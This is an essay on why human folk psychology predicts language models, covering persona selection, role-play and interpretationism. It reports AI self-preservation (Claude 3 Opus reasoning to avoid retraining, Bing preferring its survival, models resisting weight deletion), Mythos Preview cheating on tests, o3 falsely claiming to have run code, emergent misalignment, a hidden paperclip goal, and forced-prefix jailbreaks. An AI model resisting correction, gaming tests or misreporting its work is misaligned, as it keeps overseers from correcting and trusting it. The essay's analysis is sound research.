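# Why human intuitive psychology applies to language models, and whether a science of mind should hold for artificial minds

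## What intuitive psychology is, and what it would mean for it to apply to a language model

Intuitive psychology, which philosophers usually call folk psychology, is the everyday practice of explaining and predicting behaviour in terms of beliefs, desires, intentions, emotions and character traits. People developed it to understand one another, and now also use it, often successfully, on large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Philosophers, psychologists and AI researchers disagree about why it works on these models and whether a science of mind should cover them.

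Suppose a user asks an AI assistant for help with something harmful and it refuses. The user then guesses that it would also object if its developer planned to retrain it to comply. This is ordinary reasoning about people, who usually do not want to become someone who does things they do not want to do. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) draws this inference about Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, as an illustration and reports no test of it. The prediction has held at least once. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) recounts that when experimenters told Claude 3 Opus, an earlier Claude model, that they would retrain it to comply with all requests, it produced written reasoning about how to avoid the change.

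### How people predict one another

People also apply intuitive psychology to animals and machines. They say that the dog wants a bone or that the chess program is thinking about its next move. *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1997) points out that some of this talk is metaphor, while some seems quite literal.

Researchers still disagree about how people understand one another's behaviour. According to theory-theory, people have a theory of behaviour and reason from it. When John sees Betty driving towards a red light, he predicts that she will stop because he reasons that she wants to be safe, that she believes stopping is safest, and that people, other things being equal, act to get what they want in light of what they believe. Simulation theorists think that John instead imagines himself in Betty's place and works out what he would do. The philosopher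 Daniel Hutto argues that the skill consists of building a certain kind of narrative, and that children may learn it from stories, which show how a character's situation, state of mind and actions are connected. Hutto also suspects that in a case like Betty's, John simply relies on knowing that most drivers stop at red lights.

Which account is right matters when the target is a machine. If people predict by imagining themselves in the other's place, the method should work only on things that respond roughly as they would. If they apply a theory, it should work wherever the theory's generalisations are true, even if the target is strange in other ways. Hutto's suspicion is also a reason for caution in counting successful predictions about chatbots. As with the generalisation about drivers, a user can predict, without considering what assistants believe or want, that they will refuse to explain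 how to build bombs. The retraining case is more interesting because the user starts from one attitude and infers another that nobody has yet observed.

### How a language model is made

A language model computes probabilities for the next piece of a text. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, use the example prompt "The cat sat on the". The model splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. Successive layers update each token's list using information from the tokens before it, so the list for "sat" comes to carry information about the cat. The model then uses the last token's list to compute a probability for every possible next token, including "mat" and "aardvark". To write, it selects a likely token, adds it to the prompt and starts again.

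In pre-training, the first phase of training, developers feed the model the openings of a very large number of existing texts, mostly by humans, and adjust its parameters (its internal numbers) to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The resulting base model has no settled character of its own and will continue a recipe, a court judgment or a quarrel on a web forum. To continue such texts well, it has to keep track of the people in them. Marks and colleagues gave a base model the start of a story about Linda, who wants a job reference from her ex-colleague David. In the completed story, David has wanted the same job for months and writes her a lukewarm reference. To produce this, a model has to represent in some form what David wants and what Linda does not know. A persona is a character, human or not, that a model can simulate in text.

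To turn a base model into an assistant, developers lay out a text as a dialogue between a user and a character called the Assistant, and have the model write the Assistant's lines. A base model already does this passably if it first sees some sample conversations in which the Assistant is helpful. Post-training then uses more examples and reinforcement to make helpful and accurate replies more likely and harmful ones less so. A person chatting with Claude is therefore reading a character's lines, and any beliefs and wishes the person ascribes could belong to the network or to the Assistant. Marks and colleagues are wary of ascribing such states to the network but freely ascribe them to the Assistant. In their "persona selection model", the Assistant is a persona that post-training has selected and refined.

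### Three claims that are easy to confuse

The claim that intuitive psychology applies to language models may mean that a model can reason about people's minds, that human psychological concepts predict what the model will do, or that the model has the states those concepts name. People often use evidence for one of these claims to argue for another.

Psychologists test how children reason about other people's minds with stories such as that of Maxi, a puppet who puts his chocolate in a cupboard and leaves. His mother moves it to the refrigerator, and the child has to say where Maxi will look. Children up to about four tend to say the refrigerator, where the chocolate is, while children over five tend to say the cupboard, where Maxi believes it is. Language models do well on stories of this type, though small changes to the wording have caused them to fail. Partly for that reason, *Assessing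 mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) used games instead and compared the models with 251 people. In one game, the player is an employee who chooses each round whether to work or shirk, while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employer is an algorithm that adapts to the player's expectations. GPT-4.1 earned an average payoff of 18.5, well below the human players. When the researchers had it predict the employer's move before choosing its own, its payoff rose to 27.8, which was not significantly different from the human result. GPT-5 reached human level without the extra instruction. In a version of rock-paper-scissors, it adjusted its depth of reasoning to its opponents' sophistication and did better than people.

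All of that concerns the model's ability to read others. A system could be excellent at this and still be hard for others to read, as a good poker player is.

Whether human concepts predict the model is a separate matter, and Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested it for the concept of belief. They put 16 differently framed questions to each model about each of 500 cases in three domains: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in a party game, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. Some questions asked for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. If a model acts as though it holds a belief about, say, one patient, then a single number *z* between 0 and 1, its degree of belief that the patient has the disease, should account for all its answers about that patient. For yes-or-no decisions they assumed

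$$\text{logit}\,\Pr(a_j = 1 \mid z) = \alpha_j + \beta_j \,\text{logit}(z)$$

where *a<sub>j</sub>* is the answer to question *j*, logit is the logarithm of the odds, and the two constants say how readily that question draws a yes and how sharply the answer depends on the belief. They inferred *z* from one group of answers and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models the predictions put the answers in the right order 80 to 95 per cent of the time, where guessing would manage 50. Weaker models did much worse. A second hidden number did not detectably improve the predictions. This is good evidence for one concept in one kind of problem, where the unknown has two possible values. It leaves desire, emotion and character untested.

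The retraining case, which relies on desire, is less certain than it first looks. Anthropic had one of its models interview another, Claude Mythos Preview, on 17 aspects of its situation, around 50 times each. The model's strongest preference among tasks was against harmful ones, and it was consistently negative about possible changes to its values. Both results fit the user's guess. But it was on the whole unconcerned about the practice of removing its safeguards to create versions that comply with everything, whereas a person who hated cruelty would be unlikely to feel that way about becoming cruel. The model gave safety as a reason and did not strongly identify with the altered version.

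The difference may lie in what the word "I" covers. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained five openly available models on short statements about what they are, such as their weight file (the stored parameters), their current running process or their set of preferences. The statements contained no wishes or value judgments. Models that had learned to identify with their weights rejected a proposal to delete those weights 45 percentage points more often than before, and models that had learned to identify with their preferences rejected a replacement of those preferences 24 points more often. The models mostly became more willing to accept changes to things they did not identify with. So inferring from a model's refusals that it will object to retraining requires an assumption about what the model counts as itself, which is so obvious with people that nobody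 states it.

Goldstein and Levinstein hold that to really have beliefs and desires, a model needs both internal representations of the world and stable dispositions to act. They find the evidence for representations strong. One of their examples is Othello-GPT, a small model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. A separate program, reading only the model's internal activity, could tell whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. Researchers can also alter that activity to see whether the model's moves change to suit the altered board, which would show that the model uses the information and does not merely contain it. Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether models have stable dispositions to act. They doubt that the evidence yet shows language models' outputs to be stable enough to count as the pursuit of goals, though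 behaviour in games is some evidence that they are. They were writing in 2024, about models far weaker than today's.

Attributing beliefs and desires to a system may predict its behaviour well without showing that it has them. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that humans must have beliefs and desires because belief-desire psychology predicts people so well. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, sees an obstacle to applying this argument to what language models say about themselves. Human writing is full of reports of thoughts and feelings, so a model trained on it would produce such reports whether or not they were true. Similarly, a Claude model that ran a vending business told customers it would deliver in person, wearing a blue blazer and red tie, though it has no body. For interpretationists, successful prediction is enough, because they hold that a system has beliefs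 and desires if attributing them predicts its behaviour well enough.

### What a machine would need to have

Those who want more than prediction need an account of belief that does not assume beliefs require brains. Functionalism is the view that a mental state is defined by its causal role, which consists of what causes it, how it interacts with other states, and what it causes. The belief that it is raining, for example, is whatever state typically results from seeing rain and, together with a wish to stay dry, leads to taking an umbrella. This definition does not specify a material, so if functionalism is right, the same kind of mental state can occur in physically different systems, just as a clock can run on a spring or a quartz crystal. Philosophers call this multiple realisation.

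Some concepts in intuitive psychology apply to language models more readily than others. Shevlin separates "shallow" concepts such as belief and desire, which depend little on the underlying mechanism, from "deep" ones such as nausea, which refer to particular bodily mechanisms. He illustrates deep concepts with mental imagery. Some people report having none, yet they do well at tasks that others solve by picturing an object and rotating it. We say that these people manage without imagery, not that they have a different kind of it.

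Emotion is a difficult case because the everyday concept combines a causal role with a feeling. Anthropic uses the term "functional emotions" for internal representations of emotion concepts that influence what a model does. When Claude Mythos Preview repeatedly failed certain tests, a representation of desperation grew stronger, then dropped when the model cheated to pass. Anthropic does not take such readings as evidence for or against subjective experience. When people use intuitive psychology to predict behaviour, emotion matters in this causal sense, along with belief, desire and character, and one can study all four without addressing consciousness. Shevlin also separates them from consciousness, and notes that psychologists already study unconscious perception and motives, and explain insect behaviour without first deciding whether insects are conscious.

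### Inheritance and generality

On the inheritance view, intuitive psychology applies to language models because they learned from human writing, which is full of people who believe, want, fear and scheme. It would fit a model trained on different material differently.

The generality view holds that a science of mind should apply to artificial minds as well as human ones, whatever they learned from. If a principle is true only of humans and of systems trained to imitate them, this view treats it as part of the study of humans and what they make, rather than part of a science of mind.

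The inheritance view offers a causal explanation of why the concepts of intuitive psychology work on present systems. The generality view concerns what a science of mind should cover. One can hold both. Human text may be why Claude is easy to interpret, and the right science of mind, once somebody has it, may still cover Claude, a person and an octopus by principles that do not depend on text. The generality view also allows this science to replace terms from intuitive psychology, such as "belief" and "desire", with something better.

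They conflict over how much the present success counts as evidence. If the concepts fit language models only because the models learned from us, the fit doesn't independently confirm that the concepts describe minds in general, just as a pupil's copied answer doesn't confirm the original. Anyone hoping to find general principles by studying today's models has to show that at least part of the fit has another source.

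The two views also differ about systems that never learned from human text. If inheritance is the whole explanation, human concepts should not apply to such systems, while a defender of generality will want principles that still do. Othello-GPT, which was trained on lists of moves, is a small example. It seems natural enough to say that it keeps track of which squares are black, and perhaps even that it has something like beliefs about them, but asking whether it is proud or resentful would teach us nothing.

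## The view that models take on human psychology from human text

According to the inheritance view, what people write depends on what they believe, want and feel, so a model that predicts their text well has to track those states, both in the writers and in the characters they write about. Post-training then picks out one character, the Assistant, and refines it. Since that character is built from what the model learned about people, the psychological concepts that apply to people should also apply to the Assistant.

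Most of the experiments bear on the middle of this argument. Philosophers mainly dispute its conclusion, because a system that models somebody's beliefs does not obviously have beliefs of its own.

### Why predicting text means modelling people

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, set out the first half of the argument formally. He describes a writer as someone with beliefs *B* about how the world is and desires *D* about how it should be. From these the writer forms an intention *I* to get something across to a reader, and the intention leads to an utterance *U*. A large body of text collects the utterances of many writers and leaves out the rest:

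$$p(U) = \sum_{B,\,D,\,I} p(U \mid I)\; p(I \mid B, D)\; p(B, D)$$

A model in training sees only the utterances, so it learns an approximation of the left-hand side. But the terms on the right determine which sentences go together, and Andreas expects a good predictor to represent something like them. He imagines a text that begins by offering the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient. Hardly anyone believes this, so the model cannot rely on having seen the claim many times. A plausible continuation depends on what else someone with this belief would probably believe.

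Andreas tested the idea on an artificial encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of propositions, A, a third believed a different set, B, and the rest believed both sets, including the propositions that contradicted each other. Each article consisted of ten unsigned propositions by a single author. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 of these articles and then used it to generate new ones, which contradicted one another as the encyclopedia's did. Of the new articles, 31 per cent fitted an A author, 33 per cent a B author, and 36 per cent only an author who believed everything. By the fifth token of an article, a simple classifier could identify the type of author from the network's internal state with 98 per cent accuracy. When Andreas set that state to its average for A articles, the network wrote A propositions 89 per cent of the time. So the network had learned to distinguish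 the types of author, although its training data did not label them, and this distinction affected what it wrote.

Something similar happens with real text, at least for simple states. Andreas describes a 2017 experiment in which Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews without the star ratings. A single unit learned to track whether the reviewer liked the product, and it predicted the missing ratings (reduced to good or bad) with 92 per cent accuracy. By fixing that unit at its highest or lowest value, the researchers could control whether the network wrote praise or complaints.

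The supposed author's aims also affect how truthfully a model answers. Stephanie Lin and colleagues asked language models questions to which the most common answer on the internet is wrong, many of them about urban legends and popular misconceptions. With an ordinary prompt, about 38 per cent of the answers were true. When the prompt attributed the answers to a Professor Smith, who had thought carefully and wanted to be truthful, the figure rose to 58 per cent. With a prompt full of conspiracy theories, it fell below 20 per cent. None of the prompts contained information about the questions themselves, so the model could evidently give more true answers than it did with the ordinary prompt.

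These systems are old, and Andreas says they show only narrow parts of belief and intention that are useful for particular tasks. The argument is also limited because training a model to predict text rewards it for tracking a writer's state only as far as that state affects the words. A writer's irritation usually shows in an email, but their headache may not. So at best, a model learns the part of human psychology that shows in writing, which is a good deal of it.

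The psychologist Michal Kosinski has similarly proposed that language models became able to track what other people believe as a by-product of getting better at language. His proposal concerns only how well models infer what others think.

If Hutto is right that children learn intuitive psychology from stories, then children and language models learn it in more similar ways than it seems, and a model has read far more stories than any child has heard. This makes it less surprising that a model could learn the skill from text alone. But a child who hears a story about a jealous brother has probably been jealous already. The child already has wants, and only has to learn from the story how wants and beliefs fit together in an explanation. A language model starts without wants, so it would have to get those from text as well. Hutto's thesis therefore gives good reason to think that models can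 learn from text to understand people, but much weaker reason to think that they become like people.

### From many characters to one

Early writers on language models struggled to say what sort of thing a base model was. As the blog Astral Codex Ten recounts, the pseudonymous writer janus argued in "Simulators", an essay of September 2022, that models like GPT are simulators. On this view, GPT can produce a character that pursues goals, or one that answers questions, much as a physics simulation can produce a falling stone, but the character's goals are not the simulator's own. The essay distinguishes such models from the three kinds of AI that researchers worried about advanced AI had mostly imagined during the 2010s, which were agents that pursue a goal on their own, genies that carry out orders, and oracles that answer questions.

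Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, took up this picture and qualified it. They think the model is more like an improviser than an actor who has studied a part, because it does not settle on a definite character in advance. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person playing the game thinks of an object and sticks to it, but a chatbot that says it has thought of one may only be giving answers consistent with its earlier ones. If the player gives up, asks what the object was, and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits the answers equally well. They think the model likewise maintains a range of characters that fit the conversation so far, and that each new sentence rules some of them out.

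In 2021 Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic used fourteen sample conversations to establish the chatbot's first character. The blogger nostalgebraist's essay "the void" (2025) points out that developers had specified little about the character speaking in such conversations. They were using a model that predicted human text to predict what a kind of AI that did not yet exist would say, so the model had to fill in the rest from its training text.

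Marks and colleagues claim no originality for the general idea, and credit Andreas, janus, Shanahan's group and nostalgebraist among others. What they add is a definite account of post-training. On the persona selection model, pre-training leaves the network with a probability distribution over personas, which includes many hypotheses about what the Assistant is like. It might be helpful, rude or manipulative. Each training example then serves as evidence about which hypothesis is right. If *k* stands for a persona, *x* for the text so far and *y* for the reply, the model's prediction is a mixture:

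$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_k P(k \mid x)\, P(y \mid x, k)$$

When developers train it to give the reply *y*, the weights on the personas change by Bayes' rule:

$$P(k \mid x, y) = \frac{P(k \mid x)\, P(y \mid x, k)}{\sum_j P(j \mid x)\, P(y \mid x, j)}$$

In words, a persona gains weight if it was more likely than the average persona to have given that reply. The result is still a distribution over personas, so the conversation can keep shifting it. This would explain why people can get harmful answers out of an assistant by forcing its reply to begin with something like "Sure, I'm happy to help". An assistant that starts that way is probably one that complies, so the model continues the reply as a compliant assistant would.

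Marks and colleagues point out that a pre-trained model can already portray people pursuing all sorts of aims in all sorts of situations, and that developers mostly train for things a helpful, knowledgeable person might do. It is easier for such training to adapt a character the model can already portray than to build something new. But training can also build something new. Networks that began with random parameters have learned superhuman chess and Go by reinforcement, without any human examples, so whatever drives their play cannot have come from a character in a text.

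How far this step holds depends on how much models learn in post-training, and the evidence is mixed. Marks and colleagues cite one study in which language models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in their pre-training data, and another in which small models trained on difficult chess puzzles seemed to learn to solve them from scratch. They expect that much larger amounts of post-training will give models more opportunity to develop in ways that don't depend on personas. They leave open whether the Assistant already explains everything an AI assistant does.

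### Training examples as evidence about character

Suppose a model is predicting a programmer's work and has three hypotheses about the programmer, who then writes insecure code that nobody asked for. The following numbers are invented.

| Programmer | Probability before | Chance of writing such code | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| Careless | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
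| Malicious | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.35 |

The last column is calculated by multiplying each prior by the chance next to it, which gives 0.009, 0.024 and 0.018, and dividing each product by their sum, 0.051. The probability of a malicious programmer rises from one in fifty to more than one in three. If malicious programmers would give harmful advice in reply to half of all ordinary questions, and the others never would, the chance of harmful advice rises from 1 per cent to about 18 per cent, although the example had nothing to do with advice.

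If the user had asked for insecure code, perhaps to test a security tool, all three programmers would have been about equally likely to write it, so the probabilities would stay at 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02.

Marks and colleagues cite two sets of experiments as evidence for this view. In work published in 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained a language model to respond to simple coding tasks with insecure code. Typically, the user supplied an unfinished program, such as part of a telehealth app, and the model completed it with a few lines that left it open to attack. Afterwards, the model expressed a desire to harm humans or take over the world in conversations unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. When other groups trained a model on essentially the same code but had the user's message explicitly ask for insecure code, the model did not become broadly malicious.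 This technique is called inoculation prompting. Marks and colleagues compare the difference between the two kinds of training to the difference between praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in the school play.

Betley and colleagues also trained a model to use archaic bird names. It began to answer other questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century. For example, it stated that the United States has 38 states, which was true from 1876 to 1889. The persona selection model again offers a simple explanation. People who use those bird names are much more likely than others to be writing in the nineteenth century.

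A description can have the same effect as an example. Lukas Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. Told to reply as Pangolin, it replied in German, though it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so. An account on which training merely strengthens the responses it rewards has trouble with this, since no German response had ever earned a reward. (Developers can also add descriptions of well-behaved AI systems to the training text, in the hope that the Assistant will take after them.)

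The explanation of emergent misalignment may look a little too convenient. Careless or hurried people write most insecure code. If the trained model had stayed pleasant, a supporter of persona selection could have said they expected this, because the training had taught the model that the Assistant was a mediocre programmer. One answer is that the training examples do not look like ordinary carelessness, since every one contains a security hole that the model never mentions. Careless people write secure code most of the time, so repeated security holes point towards malice. With the invented numbers, a second insecure example, treated as independent of the first, raises the probability of a malicious programmer to 0.69 and lowers that of a careless one to 0.31.

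However, strict updating on thousands of such examples would make malice almost certain, yet broadly malicious answers remained fairly rare in the trained models, though more common than before. One could explain this mixture of good and bad behaviour by adding a fourth programmer, who sabotages code but otherwise behaves well. Training on code alone cannot distinguish this programmer from one who is malicious in everything, because both write the same code, so their relative odds stay where human text had put them. But nobody has measured those odds in advance, and with enough freedom to choose the hypotheses, one can fit almost any result.

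Inoculation prompting is better evidence because the code is the same in both conditions and only the request differs, so the direction of the effect does not depend on the choice of priors. If bad outputs simply made a model worse, the damage would be the same in both conditions. The bird names are also hard to explain away, because only a very odd set of priors would make archaic names a sign of the twenty-first century. The persona selection model still needs more predictions made before the results are known. Marks and colleagues offer one about assistants trained to keep their instructions confidential. An assistant trained to say that it doesn't know its instructions, when it does, should become more willing to lie in general, while one trained to say that it can't reveal them should not. Marks and colleagues do not report having tested this.

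Post-training also appears to do more than update a model on new evidence. *Predicting vs. Acting* (2024) found that post-trained models predicted text consistently worse than the base models they came from. We would expect some loss in a model that now puts most of its weight on one character. But these models did poorly even on the kinds of text they had been trained to imitate, and further training in prediction did not bring them back to the level of the base models. Marks and colleagues themselves consider it somewhat too strong to say that post-training only conditions a predictor on new evidence. Bayes' rule seems to give the direction of the change that training makes in a model, but to be a poor guide to its size.

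### Traits that nobody asked for

Human traits that developers had no reason to want are better evidence for this view than politeness and helpfulness, which post-training can explain because developers reward them. Asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". OpenAI's o3 sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro and to have miscopied numbers from the screen. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and its reasoning seemed to get worse when it did. Marks and colleagues know of nothing in Claude's post-training that would directly reward its displays of emotion, and Gemini's panic interfered with its play. Inheritance from human text explains such cases easily. People in difficult situations panic and then play badly, and a model that portrays the Assistant as humanlike will tend to portray it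 doing the same.

Human text also contains many characters who are not human. In one test, the experimenters began a sentence in Claude Opus 4's private reasoning about not revealing its secret goal, and the model finished it. The goal it gave was making paperclips, the stock example in discussions of AI takeover. Claude's training very probably never rewarded an interest in paperclips. The model gave a goal that AIs in its training text tend to have. Shanahan and his co-authors warned in 2023 that a chatbot could take on the role of a machine that attacks people to protect itself, because films and novels have made that role so familiar.

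Strictly, the inheritance view predicts only that the Assistant will have a psychology that people could have written down, which may be one they imagined for a robot rather than that of a human being. Intuitive psychology will still apply in most cases, because writers give their robots beliefs, aims and grudges that readers can follow. But science fiction may be a better guide to what the Assistant will do when someone threatens to switch it off than thinking about what a person would do.

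Supporters of this view also have to explain mistakes that no person would make. Language models that are otherwise good at mathematics have stated that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, and have miscounted the letter R in "strawberry". Marks and colleagues compare these mistakes to a character in a novel saying that water boils at 50°C. The author may have wanted the character to be wrong, or may not have known better. In the second case the error reflects the author's limits, but the book still portrays a person. They think that the strange mistakes of language models are mostly of this second kind, with the model trying to portray a competent Assistant and failing. This is reasonable for miscounted letters. But it means that the persona selection model predicts more about what the Assistant tries to do than about what it actually does, and an outsider can't always tell whether the Assistant meant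 to do something strange or failed at something ordinary.

### From modelling a mind to having one

A novelist can portray a murderer convincingly without wanting to kill anyone, and the last step of the argument doesn't seem to account for this. Even if all the evidence so far is right, the model might contain a great deal of knowledge about minds without having one.

Shanahan and colleagues accept roughly this conclusion and show how much of intuitive psychology still applies. They recommend speaking of a chatbot as playing a character who has beliefs and desires, rather than saying that the chatbot literally has them. In an earlier paper, *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan had warned against taking words like "knows" and "thinks" too literally, and the idea of role play lets people keep using them. *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024) describes this idea as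 permitting anthropomorphic language "with a degree of impunity".

A person who says something false may be making it up, sincerely mistaken, or lying. On the role-play account, making things up is the only one of these that a chatbot literally does, but it can play characters who do the other two, and an observer can tell the cases apart. Suppose a model whose training ended before Argentina won the football World Cup in 2022 says that France, the 2018 winners, are the champions. It is playing a truthful person whose knowledge is out of date. If the user regenerates the answer many times, the model will keep saying France, whereas a model that was making something up would give widely different answers.

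Lying shows up in another way, as answers that change with what the listener knows. Shanahan and his co-authors imagine a model playing a dishonest car dealer with two customers, one who knows a car's mileage but not its age and one who knows its age but not its mileage. To play the part well, the model has to mislead each customer about the fact that customer doesn't know. Its answers to either customer might be perfectly stable, but anyone who plays both customers in turn will find that the answers conflict.

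This account still uses intuitive psychology to distinguish a sincere speaker from a liar and to predict how each will behave. It drops only the claim that anyone inside the model believes or intends anything. Shanahan and his co-authors say that a chatbot has no hidden speaker whose real voice would emerge if the acting stopped, because it is "role-play all the way down". They explain self-preservation the same way. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a user that it would probably choose its own survival over his. Most of the characters who say "I" in its training text are humans who would rather not die, so a model that continues human-like dialogue will sometimes produce such a character.

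They don't find this especially reassuring. A chatbot that can send email or use a bank account can do real damage, such as committing fraud, even if it is only playing a part. They also admit that their account is about base models, and that the distinction between the simulator and its characters may start to break down after reinforcement learning. Nearly everyone who uses a chatbot today is talking to a model that has had a lot of reinforcement learning.

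In *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, Shevlin objects that the comparison with acting leaves out the actor. When an improviser plays an angry man, we do not believe that the man is angry, or even that he exists. But we do believe in the improviser, who understands anger and means to portray it, and this is why we can predict what the character will do next. Novels are similar, since an author with a mind has worked out how the characters would behave. If there is no mind behind the chatbot's performance, something else has to explain why treating it as a character with beliefs and desires works so well. (Shevlin also doubts that people can keep up the pretence. Companion apps such as Replika use emotional language and build relationships precisely so that their users will stop thinking of them as fiction.)

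One reply is that the minds behind a model's output are those of the people who wrote its training text. Shevlin compares this to exquisite corpse, a game the Surrealists invented in the 1920s, in which each player adds words or part of a drawing while seeing only a fragment of what the others have done. The result usually makes some sense, although nobody planned it. A language model might likewise stitch together fragments written by millions of people with minds, without having a mind itself. Shevlin thinks this fairly describes early models and base models, which drift from one voice to another. He finds it much less convincing for current assistants, which keep a stable character, take in new information, search the web and cooperate with other programs. The people who wrote the fragments did not have those particular situations in mind.

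The reply has a problem even with base models. Exquisite corpse produces odd results because no player can see the whole, but Andreas's small network did keep track of the whole. It inferred what kind of author was writing and wrote the rest of the article accordingly. A better reply to Shevlin would grant this and argue that the network predicts what people write because it has learned how their beliefs and aims lead to their words, just as a weather simulation predicts storms because it models the physics of air and water. We can explain why the simulation works without supposing that it contains real storms, and we can likewise explain the network's predictions without supposing that it has beliefs and aims of its own.

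So the success of role play does not prove that there is a mind behind it, which partly answers Shevlin's objection. Whether the answer is enough depends on the mental state. A simulated storm is not a storm, but a program that simulates a strong chess player well enough to choose the same moves is playing strong chess. Nausea seems to be like the storm, and when an assistant says that it feels sick, or that it is wearing a blazer, role play seems the right description. Shevlin agrees that it works well for claims about bodies and sensations. Belief may be more like chess, since an assistant that reads an error message, works out which line of a program is at fault and repairs it has used the information, whatever character it was playing.

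Andreas thinks that when a language model simulates someone pursuing a goal, it has beliefs and goals in the same sense that a robot's planning software does. He defines a belief roughly as a part of the system's state that carries a lot of information about what the system has observed, and a desire as a part that carries a lot of information about what it will do but does not depend on those observations. Shevlin goes a little further and suggests treating current assistants as "minimal cognitive agents", which have beliefs, desires and intentions and perhaps not much else.

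The strongest evidence against going even that far is the game of twenty questions, where the chatbot says it has an object in mind but has none. Shanahan and his co-authors noted at the time that a program could avoid this by writing the object down in a hidden monologue. Many assistants now write out private reasoning before they reply. An assistant that writes "a teapot" there and keeps the note can answer every later question about the teapot, and will name it at the end no matter how many times the player regenerates the last reply.

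## The view that a system has beliefs if attributing them predicts it

Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs if attributing them predicts its behavior, whatever goes on inside it. For example, an assistant that has written "a teapot" in its private notes will say that the object isn't alive and that people keep it in the kitchen. Anyone who supposes the assistant is thinking of a teapot can predict these answers and many others, so an interpretationist would say the assistant has beliefs about a teapot. The philosopher Daniel Dennett developed the best-known version of this view from the early 1970s, and a chess-playing computer was one of his first examples.

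### Three ways to predict a chess program

Suppose a bishop has just attacked a chess program's rook and the program is about to move. Someone who knew the voltage in every part of the computer could use the laws of physics to calculate what would happen next. Dennett called this approach the physical stance. It requires no assumptions about what the machine is for, but nobody could finish the calculation in time for it to be useful.

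Someone taking the design stance predicts a program's moves from how it is meant to work and ignores the hardware. A typical program looks several moves ahead, scores each resulting position, and chooses the move that leads to the highest-scoring position. A person with the source code could follow the same steps with pencil and paper, though it might take a lifetime.

Someone who takes the intentional stance treats the program as a rational agent that wants to win, knows the rules and has noticed the threat. They would predict that it will probably move the rook, protect it or capture the bishop. A club player can make this prediction in seconds without knowing anything about the code.

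This shortcut works only if the program does roughly what it should, given its supposed beliefs and desires. If it gives away its queen because of a bug, no sensible combination of beliefs and desires explains the move, and one has to go back to the design stance. The same goes for a language model that miscounts the letters in "strawberry", where it helps to know that the model receives the word as one or more tokens rather than as separate letters.

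### When a pattern counts as real

One might accept all this and still think that the program's wish to win is a convenient fiction. In *Large Language Models*, van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023) come close to this view. They ask when people can reasonably attribute understanding to a language model, and set aside whether the understanding is "real". Dennett argued in "Real Patterns" (1991) that such attributions are more than convenient fictions.

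Dennett proposed that data contain a real pattern if some description of them is shorter than a list of every item. The pattern may have exceptions, as long as the description is still shorter when it includes them. His example was a picture of black and white stripes in which a computer had flipped some of the dots at random. Describing the stripes and listing the flipped dots takes less space than listing the colour of every dot, unless so many dots are flipped that the stripes disappear.

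The chess program's moves can pass the same test. The following numbers are invented. If the program has 32 equally likely moves each turn, recording its choice takes 5 bits, so a game of 40 moves takes 200. Now suppose that an observer who assumes that it wants to win can narrow the choice to 4 moves, and that the program plays one of these 90 per cent of the time. With short codes for expected moves and long codes for surprising ones, the average move takes

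$$0.9\,\log_2\frac{4}{0.9} + 0.1\,\log_2\frac{28}{0.1} \approx 2.75 \text{ bits}$$

and the game takes about 110, including the four or so moves that the observer got wrong. (Strictly, one should add the length of the assumption itself, but one states that only once, however many games the program plays.)

Attributing beliefs simplifies prediction by using a pattern that is there whether or not anybody notices it. A being that could calculate every voltage in two chess programs would predict each move perfectly, but it might still miss that both programs, despite their different code, had saved their rooks because they wanted to win. The single degree of belief that Smolin and Wilder used to account for a model's answers to many differently framed questions is a pattern of the same kind.

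Dennett's test applies to a pattern of behaviour regardless of its origin. If a program that learned chess by imitating grandmasters plays like one that learned by playing against itself, both want to win in the same sense. Similarly, human text may have caused the pattern in a language model's behaviour, but the pattern itself makes the attribution of beliefs true. An interpretationist can therefore accept the whole inheritance view as an account of how models came to have beliefs.

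Origins seem to matter more for what a model's words mean. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, consider the idea that language models resemble photocopiers or printing presses, which only pass on what people have written. They partly defend this idea, because even a new sentence can get its meaning from the human texts it derives from. But a model can also make up a name for something new and use it to refer to that thing, and no earlier text could have given the name that meaning. Interpretationists can explain this simply by saying that the model intends to refer to the thing.

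People who hold this view also needn't believe everything a model says about itself. The vending-machine assistant that promised to turn up in a blazer talked as if it believed it had a body. As Shevlin points out, such claims have no connection to anything the system can do, so attributing the belief predicts little except more claims like it.

### What a language model would have to do

Interpretationists attribute beliefs and desires together. Goldstein and Levinstein quote the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who says, roughly, that to want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true, and that to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it were true. A man may walk to the fridge because he wants a beer and believes there is one inside, but the belief alone would not make him go. So on this view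 a model without goals has no beliefs either, however much information about the world its network contains.

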